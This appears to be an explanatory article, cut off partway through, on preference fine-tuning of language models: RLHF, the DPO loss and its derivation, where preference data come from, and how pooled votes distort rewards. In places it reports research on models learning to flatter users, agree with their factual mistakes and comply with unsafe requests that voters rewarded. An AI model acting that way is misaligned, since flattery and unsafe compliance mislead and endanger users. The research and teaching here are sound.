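# Preference fine-tuning of language models: how it works, how it differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how it changes behaviour

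## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model on comparisons or ratings of its possible answers. Usually a person, or another model, looks at two answers to the same request and marks one as better. Training then makes answers like the better one more probable relative to answers like the worse one. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful or safer, or to make their answers easier to read. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network to predict people's judgements and then trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023.

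### Answers as probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. The model therefore implicitly assigns a probability to every complete answer that could follow a prompt, including answers it will practically never produce. Researchers call a model seen this way a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi$. The probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$.

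The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. These products shrink very fast: 300 tokens at 0.8 each come to about $10^{-29}$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum that is easier to handle, the *log-probability* of the answer:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

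Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. For the three-token answer, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Most of preference training is arithmetic on these log-probabilities of whole answers. No term is ever above zero, so a long answer normally has a far lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

Pre-training sets the model's initial probabilities. The developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights to make each token that came next a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is always the right answer. The result, a *base model*, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model may follow one quiz question with another, such as "What is the capital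 of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data usually come in lists.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with most of that. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, but the training text is example responses from an assistant instead of general web text.

But imitation has a limit, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an example. Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. A useful model should contain the fact that the misconception is common, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Demonstrations show the model what to write, but not explicitly what to avoid. They are also expensive, because someone has to write them well. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier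 than writing a good one, which is much of the reason preference training exists.

### From a comparison to a reward

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The pair contains an ordering and nothing else: no score, no reason, no measure of how much better the chosen answer is. To train on orderings, one needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

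$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the first answer's reward is higher by 0.2, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.55, so judges would pick it about 55 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88 times in 100, and equal rewards give an even split.

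The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten points to the reward for every answer to the same prompt changes no prediction, so the rewards have no natural zero. For the same reason, we cannot use comparisons within a prompt to determine whether the best answer to one prompt beats the best answer to another. The Bradley-Terry model also assigns the same reward gap of 0.2 to a 55% preference whether all the judges lean slightly the same way or 55% firmly want one thing and 45% firmly want the opposite.

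### RLHF in three steps

The standard procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues summarise it, begins with supervised fine-tuning, which produces a model that answers requests tolerably well.

In the second step the developer samples pairs of answers from this model, asks people which they prefer, and fits a *reward model* to their choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number in place of a distribution over tokens. Its training minimises the average of

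$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, with $\phi$ standing for the reward model's weights. The loss is large when the rejected answer gets the higher score and shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. In other words, this is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley-Terry model, with a neural network in the place of a table of ratings.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

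$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. One computes it by averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that are improbable under the reference model.

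The setting $\beta$ determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a given drift from the reference model. Suppose training has made an answer about 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that answer carries a penalty of 0.5, and the shift is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer higher by a comparable amount. Halving $\beta$ doubles the shift in log-probability that the same reward can offset.

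Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained only on judgements of text that resembles the reference model's output, so its scores become unreliable for text that is very different. Without the penalty, the search for high scores would lead to such text. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since the easiest way to maximise a score is to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

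Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the developer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights, as they would a loss in supervised training. Reinforcement-learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead have the model generate answers and learn from their scores. These algorithms are demanding to run because they need several networks at once and fresh answers from the model throughout training.

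The direct methods use no separate reward model and, in their basic form, no sampling. They take a fixed file of preference pairs, compute the log-probability of each answer under the trained model and the reference model, and feed those numbers into a loss much like the one for the reward model above. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalised objective, so it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reference model and $\beta$. In its basic form, however, it gives the model no feedback on the text it comes to write during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model rather than DPO so that the reward acts on the model's own answers. Online variants of DPO restore some of this feedback by sampling new answers during training and having a judge sort them into pairs.

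### Where preference training sits

Developers use preference fine-tuning in two settings. Builders of general-purpose models run it as one of several training stages, often with hundreds of thousands of pairs that cover mathematics, code, conversation and safety. A company with a narrower purpose can instead apply it to a model that someone else has finished, using pairs about, say, the tone of its own product. OpenAI has offered this as a service. The loss can be the same in both settings, but the reference model differs. The builder starts from a partly trained assistant and will train it further. The customer starts from a finished product that already has its maker's refusals and style, and usually has no later stage in which to catch side effects.

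Leading commercial laboratories publish few details of how they train their models, so most of what outsiders can check comes from fully open models. Their developers release the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each training stage. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to investigate which stage caused a particular behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced flattery of users through three fully open training pipelines. They describe pre-training, followed by supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, as a quasi-standard sequence, to which some developers add further stages.

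| Model | Year | Stages after pre-training, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | mid-training on reasoning text, SFT, anchored preference optimisation |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 2025 | SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| OLMo 3 Think | 2025 | SFT on reasoning, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
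| Apertus 1.5 (8B) | 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, online DPO, alignment to a published charter |

Unlike RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which appears in four of these rows, takes its reward from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tülu 3* as a final stage, in place of training against a reward model. For the preference stage, they chose a length-normalised version of DPO, mainly because it was simpler than PPO and took fewer resources to experiment with.

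Their scores after each stage give some idea of what preference training contributes. The model with 8 billion parameters averaged 60.6 across their benchmarks after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after the final stage, so most of the gain after SFT came from the preference pairs. Individual scores changed considerably in both directions during the DPO stage. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges which of two chat answers is better, rose from 12.4 to 33.5, while the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

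*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison from the Allen Institute for AI, which also led the work on Tülu 3. The team tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately and together on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks. Adding DPO gave 72.7, adding reinforcement learning without DPO gave 71.9, and adding both gave 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gap between adding only DPO and adding only reinforcement learning means little, but the advantage of adding both is more convincing.

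The same team also tested whether the pairs contribute anything beyond good examples to copy. They took chosen answers from a strong model (Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters) and rejected answers from a weak one (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion). Training a development model further to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, presumably because it had already seen better demonstrations. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9, so the useful signal apparently lay in the contrast between the two answers.

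Speed is also part of DPO's appeal. Training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think took about 56 days, including about nine for everything after pre-training. A full set of DPO trial runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, compared with roughly five days for the final reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, calls DPO a "highly iterable, cheap, and stable preference learning method despite its critics".

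The reinforcement learning that follows DPO in OLMo 3 differs slightly from the textbook procedure. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty to allow larger updates, and reported no instability as a result. The loss for this stage therefore has no term that keeps the model close to the preference-trained version. Some of the rewards also cannot be strictly checked, because a language model judges the responses to open-ended chat prompts.

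Some models do not finish training with reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced a model of 3 billion parameters that has no reinforcement learning stage. After supervised fine-tuning, it is trained with anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss public institutions, runs preference training after reinforcement learning rather than before it. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the preference stage raised the development average from 49.3% to 54.8% on the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% on the larger one. So preference pairs can still add a lot after a model has trained on checkable tasks. It is harder to say whether they add more after reinforcement learning than before it, because the OLMo 3 comparison tested reinforcement learning with and without a preceding DPO stage and did not compare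 the two orders.

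## Where preference data come from and what they favour

A preference loss treats every pair the same way, whether an expert read both answers carefully or one was labelled "chosen" only because it came from a bigger model. What a model can learn depends on how the labels were made and on which answers the people or programs making them tended to favour.

### What each kind of feedback records

Companies and universities pay annotators to compare answers under written instructions. HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022, contains about 160,000 training pairs of this kind. Paid annotators can also provide information beyond their choices. PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations on contested subjects and questions of value, includes details of each annotator's background. Community Alignment, another dataset about values, identifies which annotator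 gave each label and includes some annotators' explanations.

Most preference datasets record which answer the annotator chose but not why, and two answers usually differ in many ways at once. One may be longer, more polite and right about a date that the other gets wrong. The annotator may have cared only about the date, but nothing in the pair shows that. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that a standard Bradley-Terry model starts out treating all such differences as equally plausible reasons. They ran experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, in which participants saw the reasons the model would infer after each choice and could correct them. These corrections improved the predictions of later choices.

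The answers annotators choose between also limit the preferences they can express. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM team drew answers from 21 different models with a lot of randomness, and the answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. The Community Alignment team asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, which differ much more in content. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the votes can't show whether people would have preferred a religious one.

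Public voting sites collect preferences without hiring raters. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. Much of the appeal is that people ask questions they actually want answered. But the site cannot choose its voters, and a vote does not show whether the visitor checked the answer or just liked how it looked.

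A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product rates a single answer. To compare it with another, the developer has to get a second answer, for instance by sampling the model again. The alternative is to use a loss that accepts single ratings. The ratings also come only from users who chose to click, and they may differ from other users. Some give a thumbs-up because an answer flatters them, a concern that became prominent when OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025.

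Products also log what users do without being asked for an opinion, such as editing an answer, requesting another or accepting a suggested line of code. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) classes such signals as implicit, because someone must eventually convert them into an explicit reward. Converting them means guessing why the user acted. An edit converts fairly well, with the user's version as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one, and the difference between them shows what the user wanted changed. A request for a new answer is harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked the old one or may just want a second option. Accepting a code suggestion is also ambiguous, since the programmer may delete it a minute later.

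Developers sometimes write or select the pairs themselves. A company that wants shorter replies can pair a short chosen answer with a long rejected one. Such pairs reflect what the developer wants and give no evidence that users want it too. The chosen and rejected answers can also differ in ways nobody intended. If staff wrote all the chosen answers and a model wrote all the rejected ones, the model being trained can learn to imitate the staff's punctuation as well as their brevity.

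A language model can replace human annotators cheaply, reading both answers and naming the better one as often as the developer likes. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, allows a direct comparison because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled every pair. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely each set of labels followed particular traits, on a scale from −1 to 1 that also takes into account how many pairs the trait applies to. The scores for favouring the longer answer were 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The scores for structured formatting followed the same order. GPT-4-Turbo's labels favoured much the same traits as the human labels, but somewhat more strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it follows simpler rules of thumb, but another language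 model labelled the traits, and two language models may agree more readily about what counts as formal or well structured.

The last method needs no judge. A script sends each prompt to a strong model and a weak one, then marks the strong model's answer as chosen. Geng and colleagues (2025) call this *delta learning* and hypothesise that the difference between the two answers can teach a model something even if neither is especially good. The OLMo 3 team made its pairs of Qwen3 answers this way, and training on them worked better than imitating the chosen answers. Because the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, the chosen answer will sometimes be no better than the rejected one. Any difference in the two models' habits, including how readily they agree with a user, can also enter the training signal.

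### What voters reward

Movva and colleagues used the answers themselves to find out what people reward, rather than guessing in advance. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few features from a fixed set, then reduced each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when both answers are the same length.

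These features predicted votes with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the full text reached 0.77. So a handful of nameable traits accounts for roughly two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so the scores reflect taste more than accuracy.

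Some preferences appear in almost every dataset, especially those for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In LMArena data, headings, lists and bold type raise an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers that chance by 48 points. Most other preferences depend on the dataset. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win in Reddit and LMArena data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. PRISM annotators disliked answers that assert a definite opinion on a controversial subject (−8 points), but disliked a refusal to express any opinion even more (−14 points).

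A model could easily learn the wrong lesson from preference data. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points, even though three-quarters of the annotators place themselves on the left or in the centre. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so people were rejecting a digression. A model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid the subject even where it matters. Something similar may happen in HH-RLHF, where expressions of uncertainty and deflections lose 14 points. Annotators probably wanted a useful answer, but a model can win more votes by sounding certain. All these figures are correlations, and the voters may have had other reasons, but a model can still learn any feature that predicts the label.

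Findeis and colleagues instead chose 40 traits in advance. For each trait, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which answer in a pair showed more of it, or neither. The researchers then compared these marks with the human votes. The table converts their agreement scores into win rates. Each cell shows how often the answer with more of the trait won and, in brackets, the share of pairs to which the trait applied.

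| The answer that… | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 75% (47%) | 62% (71%) | 73% (20%) |
| is more concise | 28% (66%) | 40% (47%) | 36% (79%) |
| is more polite | 71% (34%) | 51% (42%) | 63% (58%) |
| includes more ethical considerations | 66% (27%) | 49% (19%) | 64% (48%) |
| agrees with the user even if factually wrong | 32% (2%) | 65% (5%) | 46% (5%) |
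| refuses to answer | 59% (5%) | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) |

In all three datasets, formatted answers win and concise ones lose. Politeness and ethical considerations help in MultiPref and PRISM but make almost no difference on LMArena, where the answer that goes along with a user's mistake tends to win. The last finding comes from only 5% of pairs and relies on a language model to recognise the mistake. When two members of the team labelled 101 comparisons by hand, Gemini's single verdicts matched theirs 95% of the time on which answer was longer, but only 64% on which was more factually correct.

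### Whether people vote against refusals

The figures on refusals vary most. On LMArena, an answer that refuses beats one that does not about one time in eight. Movva and colleagues, using their own method, found that refusing counted against an answer by 31 points there, more than any other feature they identified. In most of the pairs with the strongest signal, one model correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content, and most voters picked the unsafe answer. Justified annoyance at models that decline harmless requests therefore does not seem to be the main explanation.

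A reward model can learn a bias against refusals from preference data. Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answers. After they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, and results on other subjects stayed about the same.

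Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that refusal does not strongly distinguish the answers people prefer. They found refusals in 72% to 73% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in HH-RLHF. Giving a reward model an explicit refusal indicator improved its score only from 0.74 to 0.76, while a toxicity score brought it to 0.80.

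The choice of dataset explains much of the disagreement. HH-RLHF mixes requests for help with attempts to get something harmful out of the model, and its annotators wanted different behaviour in the two cases. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, an answer loses 14 points for complying with a violent or illegal request, and also loses 14 for deflecting instead of answering. A count over the whole dataset combines both cases, so refusals can win as often as they lose even if every annotator cared a great deal about them.

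Oprea and Bâra describe their refusal indicator only as "binary or probabilistic", and a refusal rate above 70% is hard to believe for a dataset with so many ordinary requests. The indicator may also count hedges and apologies. In addition, a trait can matter a lot in the few pairs where it appears while adding little to predictions overall. Findeis and colleagues, for example, score refusal on LMArena at −0.05 on the scale that accounts for how many pairs a trait applies to, because only 7% of pairs differ in it. Oprea and Bâra's result is therefore compatible with a strong dislike of refusals among LMArena voters, and it does not show that a model trained on HH-RLHF would learn nothing about when to refuse.

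### Pooling people who disagree

Developers often train on mixtures of these datasets, and each dataset already combines the preferences of many people. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless gives each answer one reward for everyone. When people's preferences differ, that reward summarises their votes, and it can favour an answer other than the one that would satisfy people most on average.

Lists and paragraphs make a convenient example, since this was by far the most divisive feature that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Suppose that the other 82% prefer lists, but only mildly: a list is worth 1 point of reward more to them. The paragraph readers care much more, and paragraphs are worth 6 points more to them. (The strengths are invented.) The average advantage of a list is then

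$$0.82 \times 1 - 0.18 \times 6 = -0.26$$

so paragraphs would give more satisfaction overall. Now let everybody vote exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for their own tastes. Someone who mildly prefers lists votes for the list 73% of the time, and a paragraph reader almost never does. The list's share of the pooled votes is

$$0.82\,\sigma(1) + 0.18\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.60$$

A single reward fitted to these votes scores the list higher by $\log(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.41$, which has the wrong sign. The strength of the paragraph readers' preference is lost because every vote counts equally.

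More votes of the same kind would not help, because a population in which everyone prefers lists by 0.41 points of reward would also give the list 60% of the votes, and an anonymous file of pairs looks the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) call such unrecorded differences *hidden context*. The calculation also adds up points of reward across people, which assumes that a point means equally much to everyone. Votes cannot establish that, so they cannot establish that the fitted reward represents the common good, though developers tend to use it as if it did.

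DPO fits the same formula, so it has the same problem. Training can also turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform answers. If lists get 60% of the votes against paragraphs, the reward gap is about 0.41. If the reference model writes both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy for that gap makes lists $e^{4.1}$, or about 60, times as likely as paragraphs, so about 98% of its answers are lists.

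The reward also depends on which other answers are in the file. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward fitted to pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average share of votes that an answer wins against each of the others. Suppose that the file also contains four clumsier drafts, all in paragraphs, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that people now always vote for the answer they prefer. The 82% rank the list first, the good paragraphs second and the drafts last. The 18% rank the good paragraphs first, then the drafts, then the list. The list wins 82% of the votes against each of its five rivals. The good paragraphs win only 18% against the list but 100% against each draft, an average of 83.6%, so they get the higher reward. Adding the drafts has reversed the order of the list and the good paragraphs, even though nobody's preference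 between them has changed.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against ranking models by Bradley-Terry scores, partly because an option that beats every other one head to head may not come first. They also split LMArena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the strongest model when the votes are pooled, but it does noticeably worse with some language groups, and protecting the worst-served group took a mixture of four models. The study concerned choosing among finished models rather than training one, but a developer who trains on those votes pools the same groups.

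Sometimes no single ranking fits people's pooled preferences. If three groups of equal size rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) notes that pooled preferences can form a cycle like this even when each individual's preferences are consistent. A Bradley-Terry reward has to give all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

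Datasets that record who cast each vote allow some adjustment for individual preferences. Movva and colleagues used the annotator labels in Community Alignment to learn each person's preference between paragraphs and lists, and treated all other preferences as shared. With 16 conversations per person, predictions of that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature, which they chose partly because adapting to it carries little risk. Learning each user's politics in the same way might improve predictions more, but the model could end up telling people only what they already believe.

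## How direct preference optimisation works

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the exact solution for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective when the reward is known. This solution relates the reward of each answer to a ratio of probabilities, so they could replace the unknown reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with probabilities computed by the language model.

### From the objective to the loss

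Suppose that the reward $r(x,y)$ is known. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit into one fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

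This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator does not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so bringing it in only adds a constant to the objective. The rest is now a true KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

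$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales everything to add up to 1. Here is an invented case with only three possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Best policy | $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
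|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.02 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The fourth column adds up to 5.33, which is $Z$. Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1500}$ possible answers of 300 tokens.

The next step solves the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

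$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This step requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. Language models do so in principle, though many of the probabilities are tiny. The last column of the table shows the first term on the right, which differs from the reward by $\beta \log Z = 0.17$ in every row.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when one substitutes the formula for both answers in a pair, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

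$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The cancellation works only because both answers are to the same prompt. The step also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each answer has one hidden reward.

What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. The developer does not know $\pi^*$, so the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$ (with weights $\theta$), takes its place, and training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The quantity

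$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that have become more probable than they were under the reference model and negative for answers that have become less probable. The DPO loss is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l) \big)$$

This is the loss for a reward model with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, exactly one function of the implicit form differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the two predict the same choices.

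That proof and the formula for the best policy both assume that the policy can be any distribution over answers. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the closest match to the true reward that the network can express, and that which match counts as closest depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data.

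Their counterexample has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises $\theta$, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, the least probable. If $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.1, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97, even though every label follows the true rewards. RLHF with the same rewards could not lower the average. The example shows that enough clean data does not always make DPO equivalent to RLHF. It does not show how often large models have this problem, because the policy is about as inflexible as a policy can be and the proof applies to large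 $\beta$.

### What each update does

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

The second bracket gives the direction: raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, approaches 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward, and approaches 0 when the chosen answer is far ahead. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore dominate the update. (An appendix to the original paper prints the weight with the two rewards swapped. The version here follows the main text.)

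"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. If the reference model already strongly favoured the chosen answer, the pair still starts with a weight of 0.5, because training has not yet changed the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, explains that without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, the loss could reward answers for being likely before training began. The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that the reference model's log-probabilities are frozen, so they drop out when the loss is differentiated.

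Rafailov and colleagues also tried *unlikelihood* training, which has no such weight and simply maximises the log-probability of the chosen answer while minimising that of the rejected one. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model produced little except the word "when", repeated dozens of times, so they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. They attributed the failure to the unlimited minimisation. A log-probability has no lower bound, so an unweighted loss keeps improving as the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the rest of the model's language gets worse. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows. But unlikelihood training also drops the reference model, so the experiment does not show whether a weight without a reference model would have been enough.

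### One pair in numbers

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen answer and −38 to the rejected one, so the rejected answer is about seven times as probable under that model. The table shows the start of training and two possible later states. The *margin* is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

| State of the model | Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
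|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40, −38 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answer rises | −38, −43 | 0.2, −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| Both answers fall | −45, −50 | −0.5, −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |

At the start of training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, for every pair. This includes pairs like this one, where the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

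In the second row, the chosen answer has gained 2 units of log-probability and the rejected answer has lost 5. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-5)) = 0.7$. Since $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, the model now predicts that 67% of judges would pick the chosen answer. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7)$, about 0.403, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, so the next update from this pair will be smaller.

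The third row has the same margin, loss and weight, although the chosen answer is now about 150 times less probable than it was at the start. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can be the same for a model that has become more likely to write the chosen answer and for one that has become less likely to write either answer. In the second case, the lost probability goes to answers that are not in the pair.

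### What beta controls

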